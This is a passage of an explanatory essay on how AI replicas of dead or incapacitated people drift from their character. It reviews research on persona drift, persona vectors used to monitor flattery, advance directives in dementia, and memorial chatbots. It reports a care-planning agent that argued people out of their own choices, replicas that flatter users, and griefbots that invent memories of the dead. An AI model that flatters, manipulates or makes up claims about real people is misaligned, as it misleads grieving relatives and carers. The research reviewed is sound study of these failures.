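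Li and colleagues suspected a mechanism they called attention decay. A language model gives different weights to the earlier parts of a conversation as it produces each word. The share of weight given to the original instructions stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, but dropped each time the other speaker added something.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and AI judges scored the symptoms that showed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over the student's 14 turns. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models can stay in character when asked about the character directly,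 even as their unprompted behaviour drifts. If an operator asked the grandmother's replica whether she ate meat, it might therefore answer correctly but still suggest roast chicken when planning a menu.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used three measures that separate different failures:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a persona's statements that fit its original description.
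- Line-to-line consistency is the share that contradict nothing the persona said earlier in the conversation.
- Q&A consistency is the share of test questions for which the conversation implies the same answers as the description.

In open-ended conversation, one small model rarely contradicted itself (0.99 for line-to-line consistency), but more than a third of what it said did not fit the person it was supposed to be (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency). Relatives who know a replica only from talking to it would find the mismatch hard to detect.

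*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that when a persona slips in long dialogues, it often slips towards the underlying model's usual manner. The paper also describes a system that loses detail when it compresses each backstory into a short list of numbers. The compression tends to keep a broad political orientation and discard views that don't fit it, such as a very conservative person's liberal stance on one subject. A replica built this way might keep the grandmother's vegetarianism but lose her exception for trout.

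The usual manner is not fully stable either. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that indicates how far a model is from that role. Three open models stayed close to the role when helping with code but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. Emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved them furthest, and people talking to a dead relative's replica are likely to send both. A model's distance from the role depended mainly on the latest message, not on how far away it had been before.

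### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to remind the model who it is meant to be. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder:

| What the model received | Score at the start | Score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full description again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
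| Advice on the behaviour that had slipped | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column leaves out the early part of each conversation, before any reminder could take effect, so a score could fall by nearly eight points despite an 87 per cent reduction. A second model produced the tailored advice by comparing the persona's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than sending reminders on a schedule.

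Reminders seem to work better when they support the role a model already has. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a long coding session. In 17 of them, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale, often early on rather than gradually. One short exchange restored it in nearly all the models tested this way. The difference is probably partly due to training, since developers train models to be assistants, but nobody trained the models in the ADHD experiment to be those students. A replica, like those students, is a role the model was not trained to play.

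Other remedies alter the model's internal workings. Li and colleagues increased the original instructions' share of the model's attention by raising that share to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. The chatbots followed their instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding statements that fitted its persona, which raised prompt-to-line consistency by 21 to 59 per cent, depending on the task.

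Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to detect some changes in a model before they appear in its text. Researchers compare the model's internal activity when it displays a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it does not. They can use the difference, called a persona vector, to monitor or suppress the trait. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Adding it during training worked better, because the model then did not have to learn the trait from the data. But in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues found that the second method also changed which requests models refused. An operator might use a flattery vector to notice when a replica of a grandmother starts telling relatives what they want to hear. The vector would be less useful for checking whether the replica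 still had her opinions on particular subjects.

Lu and colleagues kept a model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant role. This cut harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60 per cent, without reducing the model's abilities. A replica, however, should stay close to the person it represents rather than to the assistant. The method might protect a grieving user from dangerous replies, but it might also make a blunt man's replica more agreeable than he was.

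### Training a replica on its own conversations

A replica that slips in one conversation returns to its starting point in the next if that conversation begins with the original archive and a fresh prompt. The slip lasts if the operator saves the earlier conversation as a memory or uses it to train the next version.

Suppose that in 2031 the grandson keeps pressing his grandmother's replica until it says that eating roast chicken now and then is harmless. The system stores the remark. In 2035 a cousin asks about chicken, and the system retrieves the remark along with the grandmother's real letters. The replica repeats the remark, and the system stores it again. If the operator later fine-tunes a model on everything in the store, the remark may affect the model's answers even when the system doesn't retrieve it.

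Generated messages can soon outnumber the original letters. If the grandmother left 1,000 letters and the system saves 200 of the replica's messages a year, half the store is machine-written after five years. After forty years, her letters make up 11 per cent of it.

Checking the conversations first would help but might not be enough. Anthropic used persona vectors to pick out real chat records likely to make a model more flattering, then trained models on them and confirmed the prediction. Human readers saw no problem with some of these records, and an AI judge had not flagged them either. The records linked to flattery included requests for romantic roleplay, and conversations with a dead husband's replica could contain similar material.

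Having the replica talk to itself to generate more training text would avoid pressure from relatives, but not the influence of the underlying model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. A safer policy is to label everything the replica writes, store it separately and build each new version from the person's own material.

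### How small errors add up over forty years

Suppose an operator revises a replica once a year, starting from the previous year's version, and each revision moves one of its values by a random error. The errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent of one another. Some cancel out, so the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of revisions:

0.1 × √40 ≈ 0.63.

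Now suppose that each year the operator first moves the replica 20 per cent of the way back towards the archive. Four-fifths of the old displacement remains, and the new error is added to it:

new displacement = 0.8 × old displacement + new error.

The variance v, which is the square of the typical displacement, settles where v = 0.64v + 0.01, so v ≈ 0.028 and the typical displacement is about 0.17. The displacement gets close to that level within five years and stays there however long the replica runs.

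In the earlier comparison of frozen and updated replicas, the frozen replicas had a mean squared error of 0.41. Forty years of uncorrected random errors would add 0.40, almost doubling it. With the yearly correction, they would add only 0.03.

The errors may not be independent, though. Leins and colleagues saw personas fade in one direction, and successive underlying models may share the same leanings. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel:

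| Yearly error | After 10 years | After 40 years | After 40 years, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, typically 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Always 0.1 in the same direction | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The 4.0 is probably too pessimistic, because a replica drifting towards the underlying model's view would stop when it reached that view. If each yearly revision closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap, the replica would have moved 87 per cent of the way after forty years. With the yearly correction, it would settle about a fifth of the way there.

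To make such a correction, the operator has to measure how far the system has drifted. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated person the same questions before and during a conversation, including one about what motivates them at this stage of life, and calculates how far the later answers have moved. An operator could do this every year and after every change of model, using answers the person gave while alive as the baseline. The calculation can't distinguish a changed opinion from a rephrased one, so someone would have to read the answers that had moved most. The operator may have no baseline to return to on a question the person never discussed, such as the tank chicken.

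Correction can also remove changes that somebody chose. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes of mind. Similarly, if the grandmother's family approved an update in 2050 and the operator kept correcting towards her original archive, only about a third of the update would remain after five years. To preserve the update, the operator would have to record the decision and correct towards the amended archive.

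## Care directives in dementia: the recorded wish against the present patient

Correcting a replica towards its archive treats what the person recorded as final. Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar rule for advance directives, the instructions some people leave for a time when illness will prevent them from deciding for themselves. When a directive takes effect, the person who wrote it may seem to want something else.

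The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in what looked like random order. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, quotes Firlik's description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

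### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

Dworkin thought respect for Margo required following the directive, even though she would die. Dworkin (1986) begins *Autonomy and the Demented Self* by asking why we let people make choices that are bad for them. If the only reason were that people usually know their own interests best, a patient with severe dementia would have little claim to decide, and neither would a healthy person guessing about a condition she had never experienced. But we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't. Dworkin infers that autonomy protects the ability to shape a whole life around one's own values. Margo has lost this ability, so under what he calls precedent autonomy, nothing she says now can replace the last decision she made while she had it.

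Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he begs for one. If he is of sound mind, Dworkin says, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has also deranged him, respecting his autonomy means withholding it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so his regret can't explain the different answers. They differ because he is still capable of changing his mind only in the first case. Dworkin admits that the consequences are austere, since the same reasoning covers a patient with dementia who pleads to live. He allows that we might give in out of humanity, but says this would violate the patient's autonomy.

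Dworkin's second argument is about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests in the success of what we care about. An experiential interest lapses when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving an adult the dolls she loved as a child. But a sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Similarly, Dworkin thinks Margo still has a critical interest in avoiding life with dementia, even though she has forgotten that interest.

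Precedent autonomy requires an actual decision by the patient that anticipated their circumstances. A guess about what would suit the patient's character is not enough, because autonomy does not entitle other people to construct "a life they think most consistent in ideal or character".

Suppose the grandmother had lived on with dementia and begun to eat roast chicken in her care home with obvious pleasure. If she had written that nobody should serve her meat even then, Dworkin's argument would support obeying her. If she had only refused meat all her life, her family could cite this as evidence of her critical interests but could not claim to be carrying out a decision she had made. Likewise, when a replica answers a question she never considered, such as the one about chicken grown in a tank, its answer lacks the authority of her own choice, whether the operator has frozen its values or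 updated them.

### The case for the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors can affect only the life Margo has left. If identity depends on psychological continuity, as Parfit held, Margo may not be the person who signed the directive. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

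Dresser also had practical doubts, which she explained to the US President's Council on Bioethics in *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004). Healthy people find it hard to imagine what they would want with dementia. Their preferences may also change without their noticing, so they see no reason to revise the document. She described a study in which dialysis patients wrote directives in case they developed advanced Alzheimer's, then said how strictly others should follow them. Only a third wanted strict obedience. Another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and the rest wanted them to ignore the directive. Whoever builds a replica could ask the person the same question, since two people with identical views about meat may disagree about how strictly a replica should follow those views later.

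Better information would not change everyone's directive. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, point out that some people dread losing their minds more than suffering. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for whom being happy watching the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror. They also deny that dementia is a way of changing one's mind. Someone who starts using a wheelchair may reconsider and find life better than they feared. Severe dementia removes the ability to reconsider, so the person loses sight of their old values without ever revoking them. This is a problem for predicted updates. If the grandmother had been likely to develop dementia, an accurate forecast might include an indifference to hens that she never reasoned her way to.

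In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. She disputes the claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Someone in the middle stages may still have values even if she is too confused to act on them. For Jaworska, a person values something, rather than merely desiring it, when she thinks she is right to value it, ties her self-worth to it, and cares about it apart from any experience it brings her. Jaworska argues that as long as a patient can value things in this way, her present values take priority and her carers should help her act on them.

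The grandmother in the care home might eat chicken only because she no longer connects it with hens, and still be upset to see hens in cages. She would then have kept her old value, and the staff should serve her something else. Or she might no longer care about hens but care a great deal about eating the same meal as her friends. On Jaworska's view, the staff should then follow her present value. If she merely likes the taste, it seems they should follow her earlier conviction.

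Margo's case concerns her survival rather than a meal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska argues that even a patient who is no longer a person can have an interest in survival that outweighs a serious earlier wish to die.

A defender of Dworkin could answer that values expressed in dementia are not genuine, just as we might dismiss values expressed under a hallucinogenic drug. Carter replies that a value would then be genuine only if it fit a coherent life story, but illness and misfortune disrupt everyone's story. Carter would overrule Margo's directive when a painless treatment could save her life.

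Following an earlier wish is easier to defend after the person has died than in a case like Margo's, because these objections concern a patient who is still alive. The danger is greatest when a replica speaks for a living person who has lost capacity. A care home could follow the replica's answer and overlook a woman who is pushing her plate away.

### A Dutch directive with two readings

Dutch courts had to rule on a real directive whose author could no longer confirm it. The patient, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel, had requested euthanasia, which is more controversial than refusing treatment. When she learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia. In 2015 Mrs Cornel updated the directive in front of her family doctor, who judged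 her competent. In the new version, she requested euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was mostly anxious, angry or despairing, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician Marinou Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes.

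Two independent physicians, the family and the treatment team agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and met the conditions in her directive. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the drugs, and her son-in-law laid her back down.

Read literally, the 2015 wording made the directive useless once Mrs Cornel could no longer judge when the time was right. According to *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019), the review committees and a disciplinary court objected mainly to the wording. Prosecutors argued that she might have changed her mind (Associated Press, 2020). Wijsbek and Nys suggest that she may have worded the directive this way to follow a rule, rather than to add a condition of her own. When she wrote it, the Royal Dutch Medical Association still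 required patients to confirm their wish before euthanasia, and a geriatrician had told her so.

A district court acquitted Arends in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the decision and ruled that doctors may interpret a directive in light of other evidence of the patient's intentions, but may not act on it if her behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she described. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court also set aside a disciplinary warning against Arends because the disciplinary court had wrongly left no room for interpreting the directive (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

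Dutch law gives a written wish less power than Dworkin's theory does. A contented Margo could not receive euthanasia, whatever she had signed, because she isn't suffering. A similar double requirement might suit a replica of a living person with dementia. Carers would act on the replica's answer only if nothing in the patient's present behaviour counted against it.

The disputed phrase also shows how an archive can mislead. A replica built from the directive alone could easily repeat that the time would not be right until Mrs Cornel said so. Its makers could see why she might have written that only if they knew about a professional rule that has since changed.

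Euthanasia based on a directive remains rare and difficult in advanced dementia. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 doctors performed it for six patients, out of 8,720 euthanasia cases. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, de Boer, Coers and colleagues (2025) put eleven statements about the dilemmas to 30 medical, ethical and legal experts, who reached consensus on only seven.

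### How stable wishes are, and how well relatives know them

A 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues found that most people's preferences about end-of-life care were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) object in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* that earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. They reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

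That measure can exaggerate lasting change. Suppose every patient has a settled view about resuscitation but gives it only 90 per cent of the time when asked. If researchers ask twice, 18 per cent of patients will appear to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, the most in any of the 25 studies, 52 per cent will.

Murali and colleagues found more change in studies that asked more often, but not in studies that followed patients for longer. This fits temporary fluctuation, though the analysis covered only 15 studies and could have missed lasting change. Individual studies also linked changes to distress or a recent hospital stay. A directive signed once, when the patient was distressed or had recently been in hospital, is therefore weaker evidence than the same answer repeated over several years.

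Most people leave no directive, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes, so relatives often have to say what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives do this. In the usual method, described in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and the people who would decide for them separately predicted their answers.

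*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* found that predictions of what patients would want were right 68 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 79 per cent for the patient's current state of health and 58 per cent for dementia, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random on yes-or-no questions. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand may not help much. In another study that Dresser described to the council, relatives who could read the patient's directive predicted no better than those who could not.

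These figures measure fidelity to what competent people say about an imagined future, not to what the same people would want once they were ill.

### Predicting a patient's choice from their data

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose using AI to help relatives with these judgements. They build on a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler, described in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, to survey large numbers of people about treatments and then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values, not statistics about similar people. The personalised version, P4, would instead fine-tune a language model on the patient's digital footprint, such as social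 media posts, in effect creating a frozen replica that answers only medical questions.

The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sums up one objection. If the patient left clear statements about resuscitation, the argument might go, relatives can read them without a model. If the patient posted only about football and holidays, the model has little evidence of their treatment preferences and will rely on general opinions it learned elsewhere. A defender could reply that P4 would be most useful between these extremes, for example when someone wrote a lot about pain and dependence but never mentioned ventilators. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* emphasises decisions with no medically best option, where the choice depends on how the patient would weigh risks and benefits.

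Dworkin's argument raises a different difficulty, because even a perfectly accurate prediction would not be a decision the patient had made. Others could use it to judge her interests, but following it would not be an exercise of her precedent autonomy.

A fair test of P4 would compare it with relatives answering the same questions and with choosing the most common answer. A small experiment in Singapore suggests why the second comparison matters, although its agent learned from a form rather than a digital footprint.

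### Fifteen people train a care-planning agent

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 people aged 40 and over through social media for *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Thirteen had close relatives or friends who had been seriously ill, and six couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. In four workshops, the participants trained an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

Each participant first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after answering. They could correct it before the next round, and the system added their latest answers and feedback to its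 prompt.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87 per cent. But in nine of these, it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they came round to its view. Counting the individual decisions gives a less flattering result:

| Comparison | Matches out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the agent's recommendation | 65 (87%) |
| Agent's recommendation matched the participant's earlier choice | 56 (75%) |
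| Most common choice in each situation matched the participant's | 53 (71%) |

The last row slightly favours the simple rule, because the rule takes the most common choice from the participants' own answers. Even so, the personal information seems to have added little accuracy.

The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what followed from their own priorities, and one woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. But the agent may instead have talked people out of their first choice, and a person who has lost capacity could not tell anyone which had happened.

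Some participants wanted an agent because relatives can fail under pressure. One man's mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant knew that resuscitation seldom works but chose it in most situations so that her children would know they had tried. A system designed around only her comfort would not have accounted for that reason.

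*Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports how the same 15 people thought such an agent should behave over time. They wanted to keep revising it while they had capacity. After that, they wanted it to stay fixed and pass on what they had said without reinterpreting it. One man wanted the agent to give his own decision, whether or not it was the right one. Several would let it help with related matters such as wills, though they disagreed about what counted as related. They thought its role in care should end once it had conveyed their wishes, and one woman wanted any memorial version to be a separate product.

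Other participants were less sure. One liked the idea of a "buddy" that would age with her but worried about letting it keep learning. Two pointed out that medical advances could make today's choices out of date. A fixed agent could allow for this by keeping the person's values and updating only the medical facts.

Sim and colleagues present their findings as qualitative insights rather than claims about people in general, and do not say how many participants held each view. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample and had all agreed, the result would be compatible with about 18 per cent of the population disagreeing. But they had volunteered for a study of end-of-life planning, and they talked in groups of three or four, where one person's opinion could sway the rest. They had also seen a slide that pictured life with capacity, life without it and death separately, which may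 have led them to distinguish the stages so clearly. They all still had capacity, so the study doesn't show what people want after losing it.

Even a study this small can show which policies make sense to people who have just tried such an agent, and why. Participants feared that an agent would drift from their wishes when they could no longer correct it. The same fear applies to updating a replica after the person's death. But freezing an agent also preserves its mistakes, and the agent in this study had contradicted its trainer's choice in a quarter of decisions. People who want a frozen agent would therefore need to test it repeatedly while they can still correct it. They would also need the underlying model to stay available.

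Somebody must also decide when capacity has ended. Patients with dementia usually lose it gradually, and some have lucid periods. Dworkin thought that a patient whose values change from one lucid period to the next does not regain autonomy in those periods, because autonomy is the ability to give structure to a continuing life. Mrs Cornel's doctor judged that she was still competent three years after her diagnosis. An agent fixed at diagnosis would have kept her first directive, which lacked the phrase that the courts later had to interpret, but it would also have denied her a revision she was entitled to make.

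## Memorial chatbots: quoting the dead or speaking for them

The participants in Singapore wanted an agent that would pass on what they had said without reinterpreting it. A memorial chatbot can follow that rule literally by returning only words that the dead person wrote or spoke. Most memorial chatbots compose new sentences instead, which lets them respond to many more questions but makes it hard to distinguish what the person believed from what the software added.

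### Three designs and one unanswerable question

In 2016, decades after his father Fred died, Ray Kurzweil began the Fredbot, a chatbot that only quotes Fred's papers. It draws on thousands of documents, including lecture notes, love letters, writings on music and letters asking for work (Michigan Public, 2023). When someone types a question, the program searches these documents for a passage that seems to fit and displays it. Kurzweil thought the answers resembled what his father would have said. His daughter, the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil, couldn't make that comparison because she never met her grandfather (WFAE, *How one artist used AI to preserve her grandfather's legacy*, 2025).

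The USC Shoah Foundation, which collects testimony about the Holocaust, filmed survivors answering hundreds of questions over several days for its Dimensions in Testimony project. Museum visitors now ask an image of the survivor their own questions, and the software plays the recorded answer that seems to match best. If it finds no good match, it plays a clip in which the survivor declines to answer or invites another question.

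After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in an accident, Eugenia Kuyda wanted a chatbot that could hold a conversation. The one she made from his text messages in 2016 could produce sentences he had never written. Spitale and Germani quote her as saying that the aim was to accept a death, not to pretend that someone was still alive. They also repeat a claim that the bot's code became the basis of Replika, the companion app whose 2023 update upset many users. Later griefbots also write new text, using far more capable models. In 2021, Joshua Barbeau made headlines for using a service called Project December to talk with a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

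Suppose the grandmother had left material for all three kinds of system but had never mentioned chicken grown in a tank, and her grandson asked each system about it.

| Design | Likely response | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation, like the Fredbot | Her remark about chicken that comes closest, or nothing | Hers, about something else |
| Recorded answers, like Dimensions in Testimony | A clip in which she says she can't answer that | Hers, for this situation |
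| New sentences, like the Roman bot | A fresh opinion on tank chicken in her style | The underlying model's |

The makers of a quotation bot can have it return nothing when no passage is similar enough to the question. If they set the threshold too high, the bot will return nothing even for questions that her letters answer in different words, and if they set it too low, it will return irrelevant remarks. The makers of a generative bot can instruct it to say when the letters don't settle a question, but the underlying model has to detect this, and it may treat her dislike of farming as an answer. A system of recorded answers avoids both problems only if the interviewers thought to record a refusal, though they could also have asked her about tank chicken while she was alive.

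### What an archivist would check

Archivists have long passed on dead people's words. They record a document's provenance, meaning who created it, why, and who has kept it since. They also check its authenticity, such as whether Fred Kurzweil really wrote a letter that bears his name, and whether he wrote it on the date given. Scholars who edit old manuscripts mark their own additions, often with square brackets, so readers don't mistake an editor's guess for the author's word.

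Every sentence from the Fredbot is authentic, but it can appear without its date or intended reader. Job applicants often sound keener on the work than they are. If Amy Kurzweil asked whether her grandfather had liked teaching, and the program returned a line from one of his applications, she might get the wrong idea even though the words were his. A program that draws on decades of papers could also contradict itself without misquoting him, by returning his views as a young man and then his views in middle age. Displaying the date and the intended reader beside each passage would prevent much of this confusion.

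Choosing which passage to quote can even create an opinion the person never expressed. Suppose a cousin once asked the grandmother whether she missed living by the sea, and she wrote back, "Not for a moment." Her grandson asks a quotation bot whether she ever missed eating meat, and it returns the same four words. She wrote them, but not about meat. Recorded answers carry less of this risk, because the software can compare a visitor's question with the one the survivor was answering. It can still mislead a visitor by answering "Do you hate the guards?" with the reply to "Did you hate the guards?"

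A generative bot could meet similar standards by marking each claim as a quotation, an inference from particular letters or an invention. Software can check quotations by searching the archive for them. Separating inferences from inventions is harder, because somebody has to judge whether the letters support the claim. Spitale and Germani mention the stricter safeguards of allowing a replica to say only what comes from the person's recorded words or giving the family a veto over what it says. They point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read a diary but not for an AI to write new statements in the diarist's name. A family veto would probably stop embarrassing remarks more reliably than false ones, since relatives have little reason to block an invention they like.

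### What services offer after a death

Commercial services use all these methods. Spitale and Germani describe StoryFile, which offers video interviews that relatives can question after the person dies, and HereAfter AI, which holds spoken conversations based on a person's recorded stories. Eternos announced a "comprehensive, interactive AI version" of a terminally ill man for his family. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reports on startups that build simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings.

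These descriptions cover how a service captures a person, but not whether the replica's opinions will stay the same afterwards. That depends partly on the design. The opinions in a recorded interview can't change, although the company might change the software that selects the clips. If a replica writes its own sentences, a buyer would need to know whether the company will replace the underlying model, whether conversations with relatives will alter the replica, and who must approve a deliberate revision.

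A company may sincerely promise to change nothing but depend on a supplier that has made no such promise. Project December ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 until OpenAI cut off its access, citing concerns about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent. The service later returned with its own models, so a returning customer could not count on finding the same simulation.

### Sounding right and being right

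If relatives could tell when a replica misrepresented someone, they could watch for changes in it themselves. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, studied what bereaved people notice. Each of their 16 participants chatted for about twenty minutes with each of two versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person, as in "I love tulips". The other spoke about the person, as in "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip." A half-hidden researcher pasted each message into ChatGPT, lightly edited the reply where necessary and sent it back. The researchers varied the order of the versions and interviewed each participant afterward.

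Participants generally found the first-person version more immediate and convincing. Some worried that they or a relative could come to depend on it. The third-person version gave them more room to reflect, but it didn't always keep them at a distance. In several sessions, people called it "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about their relative. Nobody made the opposite mistake of treating the first-person version as a narrator. Designers therefore may not be able to rely on pronouns to remind users whose words they are reading. Manning and colleagues did not test labels on individual claims, which might work better.

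In both versions, participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right, but one greeting his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation. A woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother didn't use and decided to overlook them. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. The question probably came from the underlying model, and many people's relatives could have asked it.

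The experiment may exaggerate how little facts matter. The bots had only a short description from a survey and whatever the participant mentioned at the start, so they had few facts to get wrong. Each conversation happened once, and replies took 60 to 90 seconds, which may have affected the experience. Still, some people needed remarkably little material. One participant exclaimed at hearing a dead friend's voice in typed messages. Others asked about things they had never known, although nothing in their descriptions could have given the bot a true answer.

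If these reactions are typical, a family will be better at protecting the grandmother's way of speaking than her values. Her grandson would object if the replica started calling him "champ", but he could easily miss a new opinion about trout delivered in her usual tone.

### How users remake the person

People can shape a replica as well as judge it. *Remember You* draws on two researchers' interviews with 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for between one month and two years. Seventeen of them used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot. In most cases, then, the users described the dead person themselves and chose what to include, rather than having a company build the replica from an archive it had collected.

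One woman told the bot about her grandmother's illnesses, her regrets and the warm memories, but left out anything that might shame the family. Another user entered the story of how she and her boyfriend met. The bots drew on this material repeatedly, which strengthened the memories users had selected. A 19-year-old said that her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she was alone and became deeper when she talked to the replica. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern expected to gradually forget those traits, because she didn't want him "to become like that".

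Users also correct a bot when it goes wrong. When a replica didn't sound like her father, the same woman told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." If the service saves a correction like this, it can affect future conversations. The daughter has then changed the replica without editing any archived documents, though she may think she was only complaining.

A replica can become more biased even if every correction to it is true. Suppose a father's replica makes twenty mistakes about his character, ten too harsh and ten too kind. His daughter corrects eight of the harsh ones, because they hurt, and only two of the kind ones. The replica now makes ten mistakes instead of twenty, but eight of them flatter him. Checking her corrections one at a time would not reveal this bias, because each correction is true.

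Some errors never prompt a correction because users explain them away. One man in the study attributed the memory lapses of his uncle's replica to his uncle's age. Other users corrected their replicas only gently, by interrupting and moving the conversation on. Relatives may also disagree about what needs correcting. If the grandmother's son remembers her as strict and her grandson remembers her as indulgent, a shared replica will tend to match the memory of whoever complains more. Giving each a separate copy would avoid the quarrel, but the copies would diverge while both used her name.

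An inaccurate replica may still help someone. A woman in the study felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the replica, it felt as though her grandmother was forgiving her, and she was relieved, though she knew it wasn't real. The forgiveness didn't need to be accurate to comfort her privately. Accuracy would matter if she told her family that her grandmother had forgiven her, because she would be making a claim about the dead woman with only the bot's reply as evidence.

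The people in this study probably liked griefbots more than most bereaved people would. The researchers recruited them from online communities that discuss digital mourning and required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who had tried a bot once and hated it. The findings about memory come from the users' own accounts, with no record of what they remembered before they started.

### When a bot's inventions become memories

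A 29-year-old woman in the study showed an old photograph to the chatbot replica of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

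SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes mnemonic distortion, a danger that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward named in a November 2026 paper. In her account, a bot's false statements about a dead person become part of how others remember that person. At worst, the invented material replaces their earlier memories.

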